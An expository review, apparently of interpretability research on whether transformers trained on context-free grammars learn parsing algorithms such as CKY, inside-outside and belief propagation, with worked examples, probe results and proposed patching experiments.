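Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose for realistic grammars. The construction also limits only the total probability of forbidden symbols, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models approximate the correct probabilities.

### What would test the claim

Allen-Zhu and Li write that it is "nearly impossible" to identify the specific implementation a transformer learns, because a parser can fill in its table in an enormous number of orders, split long rules in different ways, and skip entries it doesn't need. They therefore claim only that the models have the features common to all these versions.

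This caution makes the claim harder to refute. Any accurate predictor must extract much information about phrases, and that information first becomes available where phrases end. Finding labels at those positions, and attention to those positions, is consistent with dynamic programming but would also be consistent with other methods that build phrases from their parts.

Whether the models store alternative possible phrases as separate entries, as dynamic programming does, remains untested. The probes look for phrases that belong to the finished tree, which Allen-Zhu and Li call the backbone of the table. They point out that the backbone is enough to certify that a string is correct. But when a model reads from left to right, the symbols so far do not always determine which entries will belong to the backbone. After "3 2 2", the model needs both DP(0, 2, 7) and DP(0, 3, 7) to predict correctly,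 although one of them will turn out to be irrelevant. The models' accurate probabilities suggest that they keep track of such alternatives in some form. A probe trained to recognise a possible 7 at position 3, even in strings where the phrase really ended at position 2, could show whether they store them as separate entries.

Causal tests would be even more informative. Sharma and colleagues blocked attention links and patched vectors in networks trained on brackets, but there seem to be no published tests of this kind on GPT models trained on context-free grammars. Allen-Zhu and Li report none, and in 2026 Nandakumar and colleagues still listed finding the circuits of such models as future work.

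Two similar phrases in the grammar could be used for a patching experiment. "2 2 1" is a 7, while "1 2 1" can be a 9, and they differ only in their first symbol. A researcher could run the model on two strings that differ in this way, then copy the vectors around the end of the phrase from one run into the other at a middle layer. The model's later predictions should change to suit the copied phrase if it relies on a stored label, but should hardly change if it goes back to the individual symbols each time.

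A second experiment would block attention from the end of one phrase to the end of the neighbouring phrase. If the model uses dynamic programming, it should still recognise the two short phrases but fail to combine them. Blocking equally strong attention to positions inside a phrase should do much less harm.

The models' response to errors shows that they do not apply the rules exactly. A literal version of the table has no valid continuation for a faulty prefix. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each symbol in a prefix a 15 per cent chance of being replaced with a random one, then checked whether the model's completion would have suited the original prefix. Models trained only on correct strings succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. Models whose training included faulty strings succeeded 60 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the type of error, when they mostly chose the most likely symbols.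 These models must be weighing imperfect evidence about phrases, which a probabilistic parser could do but a table of true and false entries could not.

### The cost of parsing any context-free language

The cfg3 grammars have a fixed depth and a maximum length. Without these limits, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot recognise every context-free language, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows how much extra computation would be enough to recognise them all.

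They add two resources. Looping means running the same block of layers several times, with more repetitions for longer strings. Padding means adding blank symbols after the string, whose positions serve as extra working space. For a string of length N, the following amounts are sufficient, up to constant factors:

| Type of language | Repetitions | Blank symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Any context-free language | log N | N⁶ |
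| Unambiguous | (log N)² | N³ |
| Unambiguous and linear | log N | N² |

A linear grammar allows at most one nonterminal on the right-hand side of each rule. For example, a rule for palindromes can add one symbol to each end of a shorter palindrome.

The sixth power comes from the need to finish quickly. An ordinary parsing table covers about N² stretches of the string, but a lopsided tree can be nearly as deep as the string is long, so working upwards one level at a time could take N rounds. The algorithm cuts the tree near its middle into two pieces, each at most about half the size, and then cuts these again. One of the pieces is a phrase with a gap where the other piece was. Describing it takes four positions, the two ends of the phrase and the two ends of the gap, so there are about N⁴ such pieces. For each one, the algorithm considers about N² places for the next cut, which makes about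 N⁶ combinations. At 300 symbols, that is roughly 7 × 10¹⁴.

With an unambiguous grammar, at most one chain of steps leads from one table entry to another. The algorithm can follow these chains while storing fewer alternatives, so N³ blank symbols are enough, or 27 million at the same length.

These figures are upper bounds, so a better algorithm might need fewer resources. They don't conflict with the GPT results, because a cfg3 tree is always six levels deep and a 12-layer model doesn't need to cut it in the middle. But learning cfg3 isn't evidence that the same model could handle context-free languages in general.

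Jerad and colleagues also trained classifiers on several languages. Looping raised accuracy from 67 to 75 per cent on Boolean formulas written with each operator after its arguments, where their theory predicts that looping should help. Looping and padding together raised accuracy from 83 to 87 per cent on Dyck-2, but by only one percentage point on Dyck-1. These figures are the best of five runs, and the padding grew only in proportion to N, so the experiments don't show whether training can find the full algorithm.

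### Learning the parts of a grammar

*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) criticises this line of work for not addressing how training finds a parsing algorithm or how much data that takes. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) approach the first question by dividing a grammar into subgrammars, each of which starts from one nonterminal and includes all the rules needed to complete it.

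A model's divergence from a grammar provably equals the sum of its divergences on the top-level subgrammars, each averaged over the contexts in which that subgrammar occurs. If S always becomes A B, for example, the total is the divergence on the A part plus the divergence on the B part. This holds because a string's log-probability is a sum over its symbols, and each symbol belongs to one of the parts.

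Recursion multiplies the error from a single expansion. In one of their examples, S becomes "x" with probability p and "(S and S)" otherwise. Each S then produces 2(1 − p) more S's on average, and the total divergence is C / (2p − 1), where C is the divergence from a single expansion. At p = 0.9 the total is 1.25 C, and at p = 0.6 it is 5 C. This formula assumes that the model treats S the same way in every context.

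In experiments with small transformers, the divergence decreased for all subgrammars at the same time. The researchers contrast this with children, who master simple structures first. Their theorem doesn't explain the result, since a model could also reduce the sum of the divergences one subgrammar at a time. They prove that a model learns subgrammars in parallel if training steps that improve it on one never make it worse on another. They believe, but have not checked, that their models satisfy this condition.

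This can be reconciled with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that short phrases become readable before long ones, because parts can improve simultaneously at different speeds. In Allen-Zhu and Li's models too, the scores for short phrases kept rising while those for longer ones caught up. The two studies also used different measures, prediction error in one and probe accuracy in the other.

Schulz and colleagues trained some models on a subgrammar before the full grammar, keeping the total amount of training the same. Two-layer models reached a lower final loss this way, but four-layer models did not. Training on the subgrammar first also changed the models' internal representations. The researchers compared 30 random initialisations using a score from 0 to 1 that measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. On a grammar resembling Python, the average similarity of attention layers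 in two-layer models rose from 0.249 to 0.303 after 20 rounds of subgrammar training. In the feed-forward layers, it fell slightly, from 0.535 to 0.511.

Even the higher attention score is far from 1, and the measure ignores rotations, so these networks differ by more than their choice of coordinates. Allen-Zhu and Li studied much larger models and different grammars, but they trained each model only once, so it is unknown whether another initialisation would lead to the same attention between phrase ends.

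Schulz and colleagues also took a small model trained on nested parentheses and tested it on contexts that were unlikely to occur in training. In one set, the context grew longer without getting deeper, while in the other, each addition opened another level of nesting. The correct next-symbol probabilities were the same throughout, but the model's error stayed low in the first set and grew with depth in the second. Such a failure could not have appeared with the cfg3 grammars, because all their trees have the same depth.

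## Masked-symbol models and inference over the whole parse tree

Encoders, such as Google's language model BERT, learn to predict masked symbols, so unlike GPT models they can use the text on both sides of a gap. For strings from a probabilistic grammar, the inside–outside algorithm computes the best possible prediction for a hidden symbol. Researchers have looked for signs of this algorithm in trained encoders.

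### Inside and outside probabilities

The following grammar produces strings of three symbols, each of them x or y. The number after each option is its probability.

- S → A P (0.6) or P B (0.4)
- P → A B (0.5) or B A (0.5)
- A → x (0.9) or y (0.1)
- B → x (0.2) or y (0.8)

Suppose the middle symbol in the string "x ? y" is hidden. It comes from either an A, which usually produces x, or a B, which usually produces y. The algorithm uses two kinds of probability to work out whether A or B is more likely.

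The inside probability α(X, i, j) is the probability that X produces exactly the symbols from position i to position j. For a single symbol, this is just the probability of a rule, so α(A, 1, 1) = 0.9. For a longer stretch, the algorithm adds up all the rules for X and all the cut points k:

α(X, i, j) = Σ Pr[X → Y Z] × α(Y, i, k) × α(Z, k + 1, j).

This is the parsing table with probabilities instead of true and false. For example, P produces "x y" with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.37.

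The outside probability β(X, i, j) is the probability that the grammar produces everything before position i and after position j, with X filling the gap. It is 1 for S over the whole string. For a smaller phrase, the algorithm multiplies the outside probability of the parent, the probability of the rule and the inside probability of the phrase's sibling, then adds the results for all possible parents and siblings.

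In "x ? y", P may cover positions 2 and 3, with an A producing the first x. Its outside probability is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. P may also cover positions 1 and 2, with a B producing the final y, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. In each case P can expand in two ways:

| P covers | P becomes | Hidden symbol comes from | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | A B | A | 0.54 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.216 |
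| 2–3 | B A | B | 0.54 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.027 |
| 1–2 | A B | B | 0.32 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.144 |
| 1–2 | B A | A | 0.32 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.032 |

The total is 0.248 for A and 0.171 for B, so the hidden symbol comes from an A with probability 0.248/0.419, or 59 per cent. The probability that it is x is therefore 0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.2, or 61 per cent.

Both neighbours affect this answer. Changing the last symbol to x would lower the probability of a hidden x to 33 per cent, and changing the first symbol to y would raise it to 82 per cent. A model given only the first x should assign a probability of 49 per cent.

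Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* that no other method can achieve a lower average loss on this task than the algorithm. The algorithm also handles several hidden symbols if we treat the mask as an ordinary symbol that every word class produces with a fixed probability. Zhao and colleagues suggest that masked training may therefore push a network towards the algorithm. However, the loss depends only on the final probabilities, so any other procedure that produces the same probabilities would have the same loss.

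### Fitting the algorithm into a transformer

Zhao and colleagues construct a transformer that runs the Inside-Outside algorithm on sentences of up to L words. The first layer computes inside probabilities for all two-word spans, the second for all three-word spans, and so on. The later layers compute outside probabilities from the longest spans to the shortest, for a total of 2L − 1 layers.

Each nonterminal has its own attention head. The head for X computes the probability that X produces a stretch ending at position i, called the inside probability, by summing attention scores over every possible cut j. Each score is the product of the rule's probability and the inside probabilities of the two pieces. The vector at j holds the inside probability of the left piece, and the vector at i holds that of the right piece. To make this work, the construction replaces the softmax with a function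 that leaves positive scores unchanged.

The result is far too large to describe a real model. A grammar derived from the Penn Treebank has about 1,600 nonterminals, and its sentences average about 25 words.

| Network | Layers | Heads per layer | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact construction, 25 words | 49 | 1,600 | about 80,000 |
| Approximate construction, 25 words | 51 | 15 | 1,275 |
| BERT | 12 | 12 | 768 |

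Most nonterminals are rare in English, so the approximate version tracks only the 20 most common phrase labels and 45 word classes. The probabilities of different labels also tend to rise and fall together, so a linear map can compress the 20 numbers for each stretch of words to 15 with little loss. The next table shows how these approximations affect parsing and filling in one hidden word. F1 combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser finds. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the hidden word, and a value of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely words.

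| Phrase labels tracked | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.8 | 50.8 |
| 40 | 75.4 | 54.1 |
| 20 | 71.9 | 55.2 |
| 20, compressed to 15 | 71.3 | 55.5 |
| 20, compressed to 10 | 65.3 | 57.1 |
| 10 | 60.3 | 59.6 |

These scores show that a network could discard most of the grammar and still parse fairly well. By comparison, a simple rule that makes every phrase branch to the right scores below 40. But the approximation reduces only the number of heads and the width. It still needs about two layers for every word in the sentence, and Zhao and colleagues don't know how to reduce this to the depth of BERT.

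### Encoders trained on an English-like grammar

A probe on BERT might predict the parse tree of a real sentence from its meaning. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues trained encoders from scratch on 10 million sentences generated from the Penn Treebank grammar. These sentences follow English phrase structure but make no sense.

A linear probe on the 12-layer model recovered parse trees with an F1 score of 71.3 on new generated sentences. The exact algorithm scored 81.6, because many sentences are ambiguous and even a perfect parser cannot always identify the tree that produced them. The probe scored 71.2 on a six-layer model, 70.0 on a three-layer model, and 63.2 on a one-layer model.

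That last score is a problem for the idea that the probe detects the algorithm, since one layer cannot build up phrases length by length. Another comparison raises the same doubt. The researchers gave a small neural probe the embeddings of three neighbouring words, before any attention, and it scored 62.7. Their usual neural probe, which reads the vector of one word and an end marker, scored 39.1 on the embeddings and 73.7 on the best layer. About two thirds of that gain is therefore possible by adding only the two adjacent words. F1 also counts every phrase equally, and many phrases in a tree are only two words long.

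Probes for longer phrases are a better test. For each stretch of words, the algorithm multiplies the inside and outside probabilities to measure how likely the stretch is to be a phrase in the sentence. Zhao and colleagues trained probes to predict this quantity from the final vectors of the stretch's first and last words. As a control, they trained the same probes to predict a random number assigned to each pair of words. The table gives the correlation between predicted and correct values for the 12-layer model on Penn Treebank sentences.

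| Words in the stretch | Linear probe | Linear control | Neural probe | Neural control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

For short stretches, both probes do much better than their controls. At ten words, the linear probe does worse than its control, and the neural probe does only slightly better than its own. The models clearly contain information about short phrases, but the evidence for long ones depends on a probe flexible enough to learn many arbitrary labels.

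The result also depends on the type of correlation. When the researchers compared the order of the values instead of their size, the neural probe's score for ten-word stretches fell to 0.43. They explain that most stretches have almost no chance of being a phrase, so their order is very hard to predict. This is reasonable, but it also means that a probe could score well on the original measure by picking out the few likely phrases. A network that had settled on one good parse would contain that information. Unlike such a network, the inside–outside algorithm weighs competing parses, and the probes provide much weaker evidence that the trained network does so.

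The models' internal organisation also differs from the construction. Nearly all the information the tree probes found was available by the third or fourth layer. Attention generally reached further in later layers, as the construction would suggest. However, heads in the same layer covered different distances, whereas each layer of the construction handles a single length. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may use "some mechanism far from the Inside-Outside algorithm".

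It is also unclear how close these models came to the optimum. Their best perplexity on new sentences was 104.5, compared with 50.8 for the exact algorithm. The two figures are not directly comparable if training hid several words at a time, as is usual, but we can conclude little from the theorem about optimal predictions if a network's predictions are still far from optimal.

### A tree with a fixed shape

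Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, made the problem much simpler by giving every string a tree of the same known shape, which let them compare a network's predictions directly with the exact ones. In their main experiments, a root symbol produces two symbols, each of these produces two more, and after four steps the string has 16 symbols. Symbols at every level come from the same set of four. Each of the 16 possible pairs has exactly one possible parent symbol, so anyone who knows the rules can work upwards from a complete string to its root without guessing.

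Garnier-Brun and colleagues also weaken the long-range structure with a filter k. With k = 0, the tree is complete. With k = 2, the root produces the four symbols two levels down independently, and each then generates its block of four by the usual rules. The filter keeps the probability of each of those four symbols given the root, but removes any other dependence between the blocks. With k = 4, all 16 symbols are independent given the root.

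On a fixed tree, the inside–outside algorithm reduces to belief propagation. Each node sends its neighbours a message with one number for each possible symbol. Upward messages contain inside probabilities and downward messages contain outside probabilities, both rescaled to add up to one. Since the tree fixes where every phrase begins and ends, the algorithm doesn't have to consider different cut points. For a string of 16 symbols, it handles the 31 nodes of a binary tree instead of all 136 stretches of the string.

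The researchers trained encoders with four layers and one attention head per layer on two tasks, predicting the root and filling in one hidden symbol. With enough data, the encoders matched the accuracy of belief propagation on both. Their predicted probabilities were also close to the exact ones, although the training data gave only the correct symbol.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the networks carry out exact inference. Some of this evidence is less surprising than it sounds, because a network minimises its average loss by giving the true probabilities. Any method that learned the task well would therefore produce them on strings like those in training.

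Their tests on other kinds of strings are more informative. When a network was trained to name the root with one filter setting and tested with another, its accuracy matched that of belief propagation using the training setting, even where that setting was wrong for the new strings. In the masked task, the predictions also followed belief propagation on random strings, although less closely. There are about 4.3 billion (4^16) possible strings of this length and only about 260,000 in the training set, so the networks cannot have memorised the answers.

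### One layer for each level of the tree

Belief propagation seems to need eight steps here, four up the tree and four down, but the networks have only four layers. Garnier-Brun and colleagues show by construction that four are enough. Each position first reads from its sibling, then from ever larger neighbouring blocks. If the fifth symbol is hidden, its position gathers information in this order:

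| Layer | Position 5 reads from | Phrase now complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5–6 |
| 2 | 7–8 | 5–8 |
| 3 | 1–4 | 1–8 |
| 4 | 9–16 | 1–16 |

The position avoids the downward pass by storing a table with a row for each possible symbol at the top of the current phrase and a column for each possible hidden symbol. Each entry gives the probability, up to a common scale, that the top symbol would produce that hidden symbol together with the visible ones in the phrase. Each layer extends the table to the next ancestor, and the last layer sums over the possible roots. The whole construction uses vectors of 28 numbers, while the trained networks used vectors of 128.

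The trained networks' attention patterns resemble this plan. In networks trained on complete trees, early layers connected close neighbours and later layers connected larger blocks. With stronger filtering, the blocks shrank to the size of the remaining structure, and with k = 4 attention was nearly uniform. One head per layer can be enough because there is only one tree shape to handle, whereas the fixed-attention parser by Nandakumar and colleagues needs a separate head for every shape.

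The researchers then trained small neural probes to identify each symbol's ancestors from its vector alone. The probes could identify ancestors from the vectors after each layer up to the corresponding level of the tree, but they were less accurate for higher ones. One symbol does not determine its higher ancestors, so attention must have brought in information from the rest of the block. Probes trained on only the first and last positions scored lower but showed the same pattern.

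This match between layers and levels is good evidence that the networks combine information from small blocks to large ones. But Garnier-Brun and colleagues chose networks with as many layers as the tree has levels. On the task of naming the root, networks with three layers did about as well as those with four, and only single-layer networks did clearly worse. So a network can reach the right answer without a separate layer for each level. The researchers also say their construction is not an exact account of what the trained networks do.

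The networks also learned the levels of the tree in order, from short-range to long-range structure. Early in training, their predictions were closest to those of belief propagation with a strong filter, which ignores most long-range structure. They then matched versions with progressively weaker filters, and finally belief propagation on the complete tree. Learning to fill in hidden symbols typically took about 1,000 passes through the data, compared with about 10 for learning to name the root, because distant symbols provide only weak clues about a hidden one.

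### Learning the rules when the shape varies

A fixed tree makes parsing much easier, because the network never has to find where phrases end. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* uses grammars in which a symbol can produce either two or three others. Each pair or triple has only one possible parent, but phrase ends can be locally ambiguous, as in the cfg3 grammars. As the number of rules grows, complete strings can also have several trees with different roots.

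The paper proposes a way to learn such a grammar from strings labelled with their root. Suppose "a b" and "c d" can both come from the symbol Z. The root affects these pairs only through Z, so both should correlate with the root labels in the same way. A learner can therefore group pairs and triples with similar correlations, treat each group as a nonterminal, and use the resulting rules to parse one level of the tree. It then repeats this on the level above.

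Varying phrase lengths make this harder, because two symbols can be neighbours without belonging to the same phrase. These pairs obscure the correlations, so the learner needs enough examples to distinguish them from genuine phrases. The analysis predicts that the number of examples needed grows as a power of the number of rules and the vocabulary size. The researchers report that experiments with transformers and convolutional networks confirmed this prediction.

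The result helps explain how a network could learn to parse without seeing a parse tree. It is less direct evidence about masked training, because the root label gives the learner information about the top of the tree from the start. Agreement on how much data a network needs also does not show how the trained network parses a particular string.

### What ambiguity does to a trained parser

Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman (2023), in *Approximating CKY with Transformers*, trained encoders to produce parse trees directly. CKY uses dynamic programming to find the most probable tree, which takes time proportional to the cube of the sentence's length. Their network labels every stretch of the sentence independently, so its running time grows with the square of the length.

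On English sentences from the Penn Treebank, a BERT model trained this way had an F1 score of 95.6, compared with 95.5 for a similar parser that used CKY, and it was about twice as fast. But a model can predict the trees that linguists chose without finding the most probable tree under any grammar, so this result does not show that the network had learned CKY. The researchers therefore generated random grammars, for which they could compute the most probable tree exactly. Accuracy fell as the grammars became more ambiguous, and the researchers concluded that the networks were probably not running anything like CKY.

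A wrong answer is strong evidence against an exact algorithm, but weaker evidence against an approximate one. When a string is ambiguous, a small error in the tree probabilities could greatly lower a direct parser's score while barely changing a masked-symbol prediction. Suppose two trees have probabilities of 51 and 49 per cent. An error of two percentage points may lead the parser to choose the wrong tree and lose credit for every phrase on which the trees differ. A masked-symbol model combines the predictions of both trees, so the same error would change its answer by at most two points.

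Khalighinejad and colleagues also built a feature of CKY into their network. Slightly raising the score of one entry in the parsing table raises the best tree's score only if that tree uses the entry, so CKY's answer is a kind of derivative of that score. When they made the network predict trees from the derivatives of a learned score, accuracy on the random grammars improved significantly. Standard training had evidently not found the best method a transformer could learn for this task.

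### Why encoders miss the largest phrases

Allen-Zhu and Li compared their GPT models with deBERTa, a later variant of BERT, on the cfg3 grammars. They concluded that encoders are worse at learning the nonterminals near the root. The next table compares deBERTa with the GPT model that also uses relative attention. It gives the percentage of phrase labels in the three hardest grammars that a linear probe of the whole string identified correctly.

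| Phrase length | cfg3h, GPT | cfg3h, deBERTa | cfg3g, GPT | cfg3g, deBERTa | cfg3f, GPT | cfg3f, deBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4–9 | 98.1 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 97.5 | 99.6 |
| 8–27 | 97.8 | 99.8 | 96.7 | 95.5 | 94.8 | 96.3 |
| 16–81 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 97.2 | 85.6 | 92.9 | 84.0 |
| 32–243 | 100 | 100 | 99.0 | 90.5 | 93.5 | 77.5 |

Tree depth alone cannot explain the difference, because it is the same for all these grammars. On cfg3h, deBERTa matches or beats the GPT model at every level. It falls behind only on the largest phrases of the two hardest grammars, and on cfg3f it is still ahead for phrases of 4 to 27 symbols.

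Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the gap to the training task. An encoder can often recover a hidden symbol from about 20 surrounding symbols, so it gains little from identifying a phrase of 100 symbols. A GPT model at the end of a phrase can't see the symbols to its right, so it must work out which larger phrases are still unfinished. This explanation fits the table well and agrees with the results on fixed trees, where masked training did teach networks about the root, but the strings had only 16 symbols.

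Training time may also contribute, since the fixed-tree networks learned long-range structure last and very slowly. Hiding long stretches of symbols during training could test the task explanation. If easy local clues are the reason, an encoder that has to fill in 50 consecutive symbols should learn more about large phrases.

The probe could also account for part of the gap. In Zhao and colleagues' encoders, a linear probe found little about ten-word stretches, while a neural probe did considerably better. If encoders store information about long phrases in a nonlinear form, Allen-Zhu and Li's linear probe would miss some of it. Their other probe, which reads only the vectors around the end of a phrase, can also miss information in encoders. A GPT model can't identify a phrase before its end, but an encoder processes the whole string and could store the label at the beginning or in the middle.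 The probe of the whole string still finds a gap, so location is not the full explanation. Neural probes with matching controls on both models would show how much of the gap remains.

### The same probabilities by different steps

*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* describes earlier work, including that of Zhao and colleagues, as showing that transformers "approximately implement the inside algorithm". This is a stronger claim than Zhao and colleagues' own conclusion. They used probes to find quantities related to the algorithm's result, but did not trace how the network computed them.

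Garnier-Brun and colleagues' comparison of probabilities is stronger evidence about what function a network computes, but it cannot identify the steps the network uses. For example, ordinary belief propagation goes up the tree and back down, while their construction only goes up and stores a table on the way. Both give identical predictions for every string, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them.

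Both versions merge symbols into phrases, and a patching test like the one for stored phrase labels in GPT models could check this step. The test could use two strings that differ only in the eighth symbol, so that the pair at positions 7 and 8 has a different parent in each. The fifth symbol would be hidden in both. If the network uses merged phrases, copying the vector at position 7 after the first layer from one string to the other should change the network's prediction for the hidden symbol.
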